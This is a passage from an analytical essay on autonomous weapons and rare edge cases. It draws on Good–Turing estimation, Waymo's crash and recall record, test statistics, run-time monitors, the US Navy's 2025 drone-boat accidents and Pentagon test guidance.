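|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.82% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.57% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 61% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.09% | 32% |

Each tenfold increase in data now lowers the error rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The first such reduction takes 90,000 more records, and the last takes nine million. Even after a million engagements, unseen cases still cause most of the errors.

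### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers of a real weapon wouldn't know that there were 1,000 kinds of edge case, so they couldn't do this calculation directly. They could use the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates how often new kinds will turn up from how many kinds have turned up exactly once:

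probability that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases recorded

In the original example, with 10,000 records, one would expect about 90.5 kinds to appear once, 4.5 to appear twice, and almost none to appear more often. The estimate is therefore 90.5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.905%, which matches the true figure. A kind seen only once could easily have been missed, so if there are many of these, the records probably missed many others. If every kind in the records had appeared dozens of times, there would be little reason to expect many more.

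Ecologists face the same problem. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years, wondered how many new species he would find in another two. Ecologists can estimate the number of new species in a second period of equal length by taking the number seen once in the first, subtracting the number seen twice, adding the number seen three times, and so on. For the drone, this gives 90.5 − 4.5 + 0.2, or about 86 new kinds in the next 10,000 engagements, nearly as many as the 95 in the first 10,000.

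The estimate is useful because it doesn't require a list of possible edge cases, but developers must still decide what counts as a kind of situation. If they file the captured tank under "armoured vehicle, open ground" with thousands of other cases, it will never count as a kind seen once. With categories that broad, the estimate could be zero even while the drone kept attacking friendly crews. If they instead treat every engagement as unique, the estimate is 100%. For the estimate to be meaningful, the categories must separate situations that call for different decisions, and developers may learn that they need a particular category only after something has gone wrong.

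The estimate also doesn't describe the unseen kinds of situation or how the software will behave in them. It assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones and that the records include unusual cases when they occur.

### The curse of rarity

So far the example has assumed that one recorded case is enough to learn from, but often it isn't. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why, using the term "curse of rarity" for the difficulty of learning from events so infrequent that most of the available data contains almost no information about them.

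The difficulty comes from how neural networks learn. At each training step, a program takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the network's adjustable values to improve its performance on each example, and averages these corrections. If a batch contains 1,000 engagements, a kind of case that arises once in 100,000 will be missing from about 99 batches out of 100. In the remaining batch, the program averages the correction for that case with 999 others.

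The other corrections would do no harm if they cancelled out exactly, but in any one batch they cancel only approximately. The remainder is random noise, and it can be much larger than the signal from the rare case. Liu and Feng prove a theorem about how large it can get. Suppose that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the correction on average, and that individual corrections are about equally large for ordinary and critical examples. If critical examples make up a share p of the data, then:

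variance with all the data ≥ (1 ÷ p) × variance with only the critical examples

If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. An event ten times rarer produces about ten times the variance. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential only because they measure rarity in powers of ten.

The theorem probably overstates the problem later in training. Liu and Feng acknowledge that its assumption about the size of the corrections holds best at the start. Once a network handles common cases well, those cases produce only small corrections, so a rare case it gets wrong should stand out more.

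Developers can also show the network rare examples more often than they occur in reality. But according to Liu and Feng, existing methods of this kind can handle imbalances between common and rare examples of up to about 1,000 to 1, and those in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. Developers also have to know which examples are critical. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn that a network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. The equivalent for a drone would be the occasions when it rightly held fire, but the outcome of these is often unknown.

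Another part of the curse is that as a car becomes safer, it encounters fewer dangerous events, so its developers have less to learn from.

Liu and Feng consider the rarity of dangerous events the main problem and think it doesn't matter whether their distribution has a long tail. They are right about learning, since an event that occurs once in 100,000 engagements would be hard for a network to learn even if it were the only kind of rare event. But the number of kinds affects the total number of errors. One kind with a 50% error rate would add one error per 200,000 engagements, while 905 such kinds add 905.

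The curse applies to perception, prediction and testing as well as to decisions. It is therefore a reason to expect trouble with rare situations in general, but it doesn't explain why decisions should be harder to automate than detection. The argument that they are harder has to be based on facts that the sensors can't record and on disagreement about which decision was right.

### The record of self-driving cars

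Self-driving cars provide the best measurements of how machines cope with rare situations, because companies record their mileage and US regulators require them to report crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec.

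Alphabet's Waymo has since reached the lower end of that range. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. By the company's own calculation, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The mileage was still too low for separate statistics on fatal crashes.

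These results have been fairly consistent over time. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study from 2025 that covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. An independent comparison by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, found 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

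The advantage varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

The comparisons are also limited because Waymo's own figures cover only surface streets and its cars operate in cities without significant snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be less safe than a careful driver. Even so, Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers, and later data contradict this for Waymo under its own operating conditions, so the curse of rarity evidently makes safety harder to achieve but not impossible.

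The remaining crashes are also more ordinary than the worked example might suggest. In Waymo's data to March 2026, there were 13 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 340. But there were 73 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 139, and these made up nearly half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

Other drivers probably caused many of Waymo's crashes. According to *Rise of the machines*, which presents the IIHS research, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Crash totals are therefore a poor guide to the software's errors, which are easier to see in the company's recalls.

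### Failures that came back

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The company recalled 3,791 cars. Regulators explained that a car might slow down but not stop after detecting standing water on a faster road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. This looks like a bad decision after a successful detection, although judging the water's depth could also count as perception.

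In another failure, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports a total of at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Waymo stopped using freeways, recalled its fleet, updated the software and began returning to freeways in July.

The problem recurred in November. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a construction zone on one freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended its freeway service everywhere.

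In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars but had no final fix for the problem, so it kept them off freeways. The other recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Waymo had already fixed that with new software.

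These events are rare per mile. Waymo has said its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate eleven incidents in under six weeks come to about one per two million miles. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, since most of the driving was on other roads. But roadworks are common, and a large fleet encounters them constantly. As a fleet grows, it can have more failures even while its failure rate falls. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while the crash rate per million miles was falling.

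It is unclear whether perception or decision-making was at fault in the construction zones. According to the June recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars may have given too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway (a bad decision), failed to recognise the roadworks (a failure of perception), or both.

School buses are a similar case. Waymo's cars had passed stopped buses that were flashing their red lights, and the company finished installing a fix in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that federal regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents they knew of had happened after it.

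Both cases suggest the worked example is too optimistic in treating a kind of situation as familiar after one sighting. If the software needed ten sightings, a million recorded engagements would leave about 46% of 1,000 equally rare kinds unfamiliar. Those unfamiliar kinds would cause about 70% of all errors, instead of almost none. Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee a fix either, as with the Patriot, whose testers already knew it could mistake aircraft for missiles.

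Rare situations can also affect many machines at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. The worked example treats every engagement as independent, but vehicles running identical software can make the same mistake in many places within an hour. If friendly troops had just captured twenty tanks, a swarm of drones searching the area could misidentify all of them.

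Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies' overall safety figures can serve as publicity and play down such edge cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). His warning is reasonable, but Waymo's reduction in injuries shows that a system can handle some rare situations badly and still be much safer overall than the people it replaces.

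### What changes in war

Much of this success depends on conditions that war lacks. An enemy has good reason to find situations that a drone handles badly and create them, whereas road workers who put out cones aren't trying to confuse Waymo.

Suppose an enemy finds out that the software in the worked example fails half the time against one unseen kind of disguise. By chance the disguise would appear once in 100,000 engagements. The enemy now uses it in 5% of them, which raises the total error rate from 0.55% to about 3%:

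0.95 × 0.55% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3%

The software is no worse than before, but the enemy has turned a rare case into a common one. The Good–Turing estimate would not reflect this change, because it relies on records from before the enemy adopted the disguise. The paint and tyres on Russian aircraft and the heaters inside decoys are real attempts to make rare cases common, though their effect is uncertain.

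The developers have one advantage, because a trick used often soon gives them plenty of examples. The error rate then depends on how quickly each side adapts. If the enemy introduces a new disguise every four weeks and the developers need one week to respond, the drone is vulnerable for a quarter of the time, and the disguises add about 0.6 percentage points to the error rate on average. If the response takes four weeks or longer, they add about 2.5 points all the time. Ukraine's acoustic sensors show that some detection software can be updated in a week. A one-week response would be much harder under a contract that requires a new acceptance test for every change to target recognition, as the sample requirement for the example drone does.

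Retraining also works only if the trick leaves a visible difference, which a false surrender may not.

Engagement data are scarcer than driving data. Waymo's cars are normally intact after a mistake, with complete recordings on board, while an attack drone destroys itself. An army at peace has no new engagements to record, so it has to rely on exercises, old wars or other countries' data.

Conditions also change faster in war. City streets look much the same from one year to the next, so the mileage that made Waymo safer remains useful as it accumulates over years. On a battlefield, new equipment, new camouflage or a change of season can make much of a military record misleading. Suppose a force records 10,000 engagements every two months, but each record is out of date after two months. In the worked example, its usable records would never cover more than about 9.5% of the kinds of edge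 case, however long the war lasted.

A change of place can be just as damaging as the passing of time, as Maven's poor results in the Philippines showed.

### General-purpose models and unseen cases

The most serious objection to the worked example is that its 50% error rate on unseen cases may be too high. General-purpose models, such as language models and models that combine language with images, learn from a wide range of material and may not need to have seen a particular situation to handle it correctly. A model that has learned what surrender is from this material might recognise one even if the gesture was missing from its military training data.

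If such a model cut the error rate on unseen cases from 50% to 5%, the drone's total error rate would fall by 74%, far more than a tenfold improvement on familiar cases would achieve. Unseen situations would still arise just as often, but the software would make fewer errors in them, so the phrase "shrinking the tail", which people often use for this, is imprecise.

Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, so it is possible to learn without huge amounts of specialised data. They call general-purpose models a promising way to make up for missing data, but warn that such models can invent facts. They wrote this in 2024, and the models have improved greatly since then, so the case for using them is probably stronger now.

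Better reasoning can't supply a fact that the drone has no way of knowing, however. Suppose a fifth of unseen cases depend on such facts, for example who is inside a captured tank. The error rate on those stays at 50%, while the rate on the others falls to 5%. The average for unseen cases is then:

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

The total error rate still falls by 59%. But cases that depend on missing facts, which make up only about 0.2% of engagements, now cause 40% of the remaining errors. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors would be ones that better reasoning alone can't correct.

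It is hard to tell how close current models are to a 5% error rate in real engagements. Tests in simulated conflicts don't answer this question, for the reasons given earlier. A convincing test must present the facts as a drone would receive them and include situations that the model's developers hadn't seen. Good results on such a test would be strong evidence against the worked example's assumption.

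### Simulating the rare cases

Developers can simulate a captured tank as often as they like, so situations that are rare in the real world need not be rare in training. The automated dogfights showed that software can learn a difficult skill largely in simulation when the goal is clear and the physics is well understood.

Liu and Feng developed a method called dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains the other vehicles in a simulation to behave in ways that are likely to expose a self-driving car's weaknesses. It learns only from the moments that matter for safety, which greatly reduces the noise in training. The method was a significant advance for testing driving software, but Liu and Feng also report that many existing ways of generating dangerous situations can handle only short episodes with few moving objects. They add that a simulator that models human behaviour inaccurately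 can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

For engagement decisions, designers also have to think of the situations they simulate. Suppose they think of half of the 905 unseen kinds, and simulation makes the software as good at handling those as it is at handling familiar ones. The total error rate would fall by 41%, but the kinds nobody thought of would still cause 69% of the remaining errors.

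Even when designers have imagined a situation, the system may still handle it badly. Roadworks are easy to imagine, and Waymo had real examples from the spring, but its cars still drove into closed lanes that autumn. Simulation is most likely to help with rare situations that are easy to describe and have an undisputed right answer, such as a tank half hidden by smoke. It is less likely to help when people disagree about whether an attack would be proportionate, because the designers would have to settle the disagreement before they could score the result.

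### Users who accept more errors

Some armed forces will use a weapon that makes far more errors than any carmaker could tolerate. Russia continued to develop the V2U drone despite civilian casualties, and many Ukrainian crews would welcome a drone that hits its target three times out of four. For these users, rare situations may not be the main problem. If terminal guidance fails in 25% of ordinary attacks, the unseen cases in the worked example account for less than 2% of all failures, and developers should concentrate on ordinary attacks.

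But counting errors treats them all as equally serious. Most failures of terminal guidance are misses, which cost a cheap drone and an opportunity. An error in an unseen case might instead be an attack on friendly troops or on people who have surrendered. Suppose an error in an ordinary case does one unit of harm and an error in an unseen case does 99, the ratio used earlier for the cost of a wrongful strike. For every 100,000 engagements, the harm would be:

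ordinary cases: 99,095 × 25% × 1 ≈ 24,800

unseen cases: 905 × 50% × 99 ≈ 44,800

Unseen cases cause less than 2% of the failures but about 64% of the harm. This calculation is deliberately unfavourable to the drone, because some errors in unseen cases would be harmless misses, and some ordinary errors would hit the wrong people. If an error in an unseen case did only ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the share of harm from unseen cases would fall to about 15%.

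An army that tolerates many errors therefore has good reason to field a drone that often misses, but that tolerance is a weak reason to let the drone choose its own targets. The army can decide how many drones to waste, but civilians and surrendering soldiers suffer much of the harm from wrongful attacks and have no say in what error rate is acceptable.

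## Testing and limiting systems for rare situations

Armed forces have to estimate a system's error rate before they can decide what rate to accept, but estimating the rate of rare errors takes more trials than most of them could run. Testers can test rare situations more often than they occur in use, but only the situations that they or their software can produce. Designers can restrict where, when and at what a weapon may fire, which reduces the harm from situations that nobody foresaw.

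### What a clean test record proves

A drone that gets through 300 test engagements without an error may still have an error rate well above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without an error is:

(1 − p)^n

This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A higher error rate is still possible, but it would produce an error-free record this long less than one time in twenty.

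| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If one error occurs in n trials, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

Good products can also fail under the rule. The example drone's sample requirement allowed it to propose at most 0.5% of the other vehicles it saw, and testers could demonstrate this with 600 different vehicles and no false proposals. A drone that actually proposes 0.4% of such vehicles meets the requirement but would pass that test only about 9% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate about 28 times lower than the limit. Testers can make the test fairer by permitting a few errors, but they then need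 to test more vehicles.

Even 30,000 trials without an error show little about one particular edge case. If a captured tank turns up once in 100,000 engagements, there is a 74% chance that none will appear in 30,000 trials. A test result showing an overall error rate below 1 in 10,000 could therefore be correct even if the drone would attack every captured tank it met, endangering the tank's new crew.

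To show that the drone errs in fewer than 1% of encounters with captured tanks, testers need about 300 such encounters without an error. Waiting for them to occur naturally would take about 30 million engagements. A force that recorded 10,000 engagements every two months would need 500 years.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Strictly, a new version starts the count again, so a developer who released weekly updates would need 30,000 new trials every week. Testers can reasonably carry over some evidence when programmers change a few lines of ordinary code, but retraining a neural network can alter many of its values at once. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) points out that training twice on the same data may produce different models. Ilachinski argued that a single certification could never be enough for weapons that learn from experience,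 and that testers would have to repeat it at intervals that depend on what the system has been through.

### Making rare situations common in tests

The least expensive remedy is a scenario library, a collection of situations with agreed right answers on which testers run every new version of the system. With 300 scenes for each of 1,000 kinds of edge case, 300,000 simulated engagements would contain as many examples of each kind as 30 million real ones. But the scenes have to differ in ways that matter. If its designers vary the light and the camera angle but always put a flag on a captured tank, a drone may pass by learning to recognise flags.

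Developers can also tune their software to a test library they know. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires independent test data that testers never share with the developers. These data must not repeat any training example and must include examples unlike those in the training set. This prevents developers from memorising the answers, but testers still have to think of the unfamiliar examples.

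Testing is also difficult because the answers to the six questions about an attack can combine in thousands of ways. The manual recommends techniques such as combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the interactions between inputs. If each question has four possible answers, about twenty well-chosen scenes can include every pair of answers at least once. But some failures happen only when three circumstances occur together. The Patriot launch that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 required a false missile track, a battery in automatic mode and an order to ready the launchers, so a test of every pair could have missed it.

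In differential testing, another of the manual's techniques, testers give the same input to two similar programs and treat any difference in output as a sign of a fault. This is useful where nobody has written down the right answer. It would not help with the captured tank, since both programs would probably classify it as a target.

#### Simulation weighted towards rare events

A simulator that presented situations as often as they really occur would waste nearly all its time on ordinary ones. Testers can instead make rare situations common and correct the results for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

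In the example, captured tanks appear in one engagement in 100,000. Testers could include one in a tenth of their simulated engagements, which is 10,000 times too often, and count each resulting error as 1/10,000 of an error. If 10,000 runs include 1,000 captured tanks and the drone wrongly attacks 500 of them, the estimated contribution to the real error rate is:

(500 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in 200,000 engagements

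Without the weighting, testers would need 200,000 runs to expect one such error. But the correction depends on knowing how often captured tanks occur. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the estimate is 100 times too low. The estimate also omits any situation missing from the simulator, however common it is on the battlefield.

The manual calls for combining simulation with real equipment to test "infrequent and dangerous conditions". For instance, a real drone could fly over an empty range while a computer adds tanks and civilians to its camera picture. This tests the onboard computer in real wind and vibration, without endangering anyone if the drone makes a bad decision. Testers still need to check the simulated part against reality, and the manual tells them to concentrate on how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings.

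#### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of working through a list of scenarios. Researchers developed it in the mid-2010s to look for mid-air near misses that a new aircraft collision-avoidance system would fail to prevent. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as wind gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. After each run, the program receives a score that is higher if the system failed and higher if the disturbances were likely. It uses the scores to choose what to try next, and gradually finds the most probable ways for the system to fail.

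For the example drone, the search might find that the tracker jumps from a tank to a tractor when the sun is low and the tank passes behind two trees in quick succession. A human tester might never have tried that combination. But the search can vary only the settings the simulator has, and someone has to define in advance what counts as a failure. If the simulator has no setting for who is inside a tank, the search can't find the case of the captured tank. Finding no failures also doesn't put an upper bound on the error rate, because the search doesn't sample situations at random.

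People can also search for situations in which a system fails, often as a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system as an enemy would. For AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's manual requires that live-fire testing, which covers a system's lethality and its ability to survive attack, include attempts to deceive the software and corrupt the data it learns from. Red teams can invent tricks that no simulator contains, such as putting a heater inside a decoy. But they have limited time, money and knowledge of the enemy, who may not use the tricks they think of in peacetime.

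#### Fielding in stages

The remaining method is to collect situations from real use. A force could begin with a few drones over open farmland, with an operator approving every attack, and expand to other conditions only as its record of use grows. It could also run new decision software in the background on drones that people control, without giving the software control of the weapons, and examine the cases in which it would have attacked but the operator didn't. Sometimes the operator will have been wrong.

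Staged use has official support in the US. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Navy to develop autonomous systems in repeated rounds, using feedback from users, as commercial firms do, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). The advice is sound if each round produces records good enough to learn from, but these are harder to get when the drone destroys itself in the attack.

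After 3,000 engagements without a failure in the first stage, the upper bound on the failure rate is still as high as 1 in 1,000, and it applies only to that stage's conditions. If the system is then used in villages, the count starts again from zero.

### Limits that don't require foresight

A time limit on the search can reduce the danger from the captured tank even if the drone's designers never thought of that case. Suppose that tanks in the search area change hands on average once every 100 hours. If the commander checks the situation just before launch and the drone searches for 30 minutes, the chance that a tank changes hands during the search is about 0.5%. If the drone searches for ten hours, the chance is nearly 10%. The same limit reduces the danger from a ceasefire, an evacuation that takes a new route, or any other change that could make the commander's information out of date.

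Limits on area and target type also reduce the harm a bad decision can do. A drone that may attack only inside an empty stretch of farmland will not harm anyone in the next town if it misjudges a bus there. Restricting it to armoured vehicles protects most civilians from an odd decision, but not a friendly crew in a captured tank. However, the drone will miss legitimate targets outside its limits, and an army under pressure has a reason to keep widening them.

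The limits also have to hold when the main software is wrong. One way to ensure this is a run-time monitor, a simple program that can override a complicated one. The complicated program flies the drone and proposes attacks. The monitor checks a few conditions and switches to a default action if any of them fails. For the version of the drone that needs approval, it might check that:

- the drone is inside its permitted area
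- its permitted time has not run out
- the proposed target is of a permitted type
- an operator has approved the attack
- the camera has held the target without a gap of more than two seconds.

Five yes-or-no conditions have only 32 combinations, so testers can try every one, which is impossible for a neural network that takes a whole image as input. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American F-16s applies the same principle to a pilot instead of the complicated program. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted.

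A monitor is only as reliable as its measurements. If an enemy fakes the satellite signals the drone navigates by, the monitor may calculate that the drone is still over farmland when it is over a village. A second method of navigation would help if the same interference doesn't affect both. The monitor's check of the target type depends on the recognition software, so it is much weaker than its check of the time.

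The checks can also raise false alarms. If each of the five wrongly stops 1% of missions, together they wrongly stop about 5%. Crews who lose one mission in twenty may look for a way to switch the checks off.

A more ambitious monitor would detect when the drone is in a situation unlike those it trained for. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) recommended designing autonomous systems so that people or other machines could easily tell, during use, whether a system was within its "envelope of competence", and act if it was not. Software can already flag some unfamiliar pictures, for example by measuring how far they differ from the training data. This could catch a lens covered in rain or a tank without a turret, but not the captured tank, which looks normal.

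### Why turning back is not always safe

A monitor that stops a mission has to switch the system to some other behaviour. The sample requirement specified that the example drone should fly home when its link fails. It also allowed wind of up to 10 metres per second, and these two provisions can conflict.

Say the drone flies at 20 metres per second through the air, has a 40-minute battery and starts 18 kilometres from its search area. With the wind behind it, it covers the ground at 30 metres per second and arrives in ten minutes. Flying home against the same wind, it covers only 10 metres per second and needs 30 minutes, so it would have to turn back as soon as it arrived. If the link failed after five minutes of searching and the drone then turned for home, it would come down three kilometres short with a warhead on board.

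The other defaults have problems of their own.

| Default when the link fails | When it works | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | Enough battery, working navigation and a clear route | The enemy follows it to the launch crew, or friendly air defences fail to recognise it |
| Circle and wait | The interruption is brief | The battery runs out and the drone falls wherever it happens to be |
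| Land on the spot | The ground is empty | Civilians find the warhead, or the enemy captures the drone |
| Fly to a disposal point and crash | People have checked that the point is empty | Someone has moved there since |
| Complete an approved attack | The drone is seconds from impact | The crew surrenders, or civilians approach |

As the loss of the Tornado showed, friendly air defences can endanger even a returning aircraft with a crew and identification equipment.

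Much of the difficulty comes from using one default for both the vehicle and its weapon. Disarming the warhead is usually the safer choice when the drone is searching for targets on farmland, where missing a tank matters relatively little. The best place to send the vehicle depends on the battery, the wind and who is on the ground. A designer could have the drone disarm the warhead first, climb for half a minute to try to regain the signal, and then go home or to a disposal point depending on its remaining charge.

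An enemy can also exploit a predictable default. If every drone turns back when it loses its link, the enemy can stop a whole attack by jamming the links, without shooting anything down. This is a strong military argument for letting drones continue alone, but doing so doesn't improve their decisions.

### The US Navy's drone-boat trials of 2025

Two accidents off California in the summer of 2025 show how a safety rule and a state that seems safe can each become dangerous. Both involved small unmanned boats that the Pentagon was testing for Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. One type was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which is about five metres long and made by the American company BlackSea Technologies.

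Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account of a test from Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven. On 23 June, support vessels were towing uncrewed boats called GARCs out of a harbour to test control software from two contractors, L3Harris and Anduril. The boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, a precaution meant to last until they were well out to sea. Autonomy mode then switched on in one of the boats running L3Harris software. That mode required the boat to stay 80 metres away from every other object, so it accelerated while still tied to the vessel towing it.

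Keeping a distance is a sensible limit in open water, but a boat on a short towrope can't do it. The GARC swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. It then turned back and sped towards the overturned vessel, for reasons that remain unclear. The captain of another towboat steered between the drone and the man in the water while a third crew pulled him out. The episode lasted three minutes, and the rescued captain escaped serious injury.

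A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation had found an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. According to Manson, a safety investigation traced it to an operator on the dock who had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator didn't work for the company. Reuters cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both of that summer's accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software.

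These explanations are compatible, because a mistaken message can do this much damage only if the software accepts it. The boat apparently could not check whether it was under tow, and the captain could not take control of it.

The Navy halted the exercise and added safety procedures. Manson reports that the boats also received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and that rival companies were to share safety lessons. The button is a simple check that doesn't depend on the complicated software. These changes make an accidental start less likely, but a captain towing a boat that has already started would still need a way to stop it.

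In the second accident, in July, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, went over its deck and landed in the water on the other side. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stationary boat from the video as probably a Corsair, made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, and the moving one as probably a GARC.

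Stopping is a safe default for a boat only if everything nearby avoids the stationary boat. It is unclear why the second boat didn't. The only public explanation is the general one Reuters obtained from its unnamed source, and no official cause or specific fix for this collision appears to have been published. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million after the collision, according to two other people who spoke to Reuters, but officials did not explain the decision.

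Both accidents involved ordinary situations, since boats often need a tow and often break down. A scenario library could easily have included "autonomy switches on under tow" and "boat ahead has stopped" if someone had thought to add them. The trials were still useful because they exposed the faults before the boats carried live ammunition, and the Navy could recover the boats and question the people involved.

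The June accident happened less than two months before Replicator's deadline, and Manson describes growing pressure to deliver. Haste may therefore have contributed, but no published finding establishes that it did. The programme had delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline instead of thousands.

Both types of boat have since moved closer to regular use in war. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that a GARC helped sink a retired warship off Hawaii on 17 July 2026, in the type's first live-fire exercise. The same month, US forces used three Corsairs to strike a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat. It is unclear how much either type did without an operator, so these events are weak evidence that the autonomy software has become reliable.

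### US test guidance and the people who apply it

In 2017 Ilachinski found that the Pentagon's testing of autonomous weapons did not match its policy. Directive 3000.09 called for tests of unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings and against enemies who adapt, but existing test practice accounted for neither. Testers mostly used closed, scripted settings.

The Department of Defense's manual, which took effect in December 2024, closes part of that gap. It governs operational testing, which establishes whether a system works in realistic conditions, and extends this work to systems already in service. Programmes need a plan for monitoring fielded systems and criteria for when to test them again. Testers must help detect when the data a system receives in use drift from its training data. They must also support safeguards such as automatic disengagement and a return to earlier versions or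 "safer modes".

The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no acceptable failure rate. This is defensible, because a reconnaissance boat and an attack drone need different standards, but it leaves each programme to decide how much evidence is enough. The manual, which contains the Pentagon's main rules for operational testing, also excludes two kinds of AI. One is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, the method behind the automated dogfights. The other is generative AI, which includes the general-purpose language models that might handle unseen cases best. The Pentagon intends to add procedures for both technologies when they mature.

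The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, in which engineers look for faults during development. The department followed it in September 2025 with a companion guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set requirements for testers and guidebooks explain how to meet them.

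The office that wrote the manual lost staff while the guidance was growing. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo that Hegseth signed on 27 May 2025, argued that the office had redundant functions that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. The staff cuts were large, but the office later regained some posts, as figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show.

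| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different figures for the Pentagon testing office's staff before the cut. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put it at 94 people, including 82 civilians, while a later press account gave 126 civilian posts. All the sources give 30 civilians after the cut.

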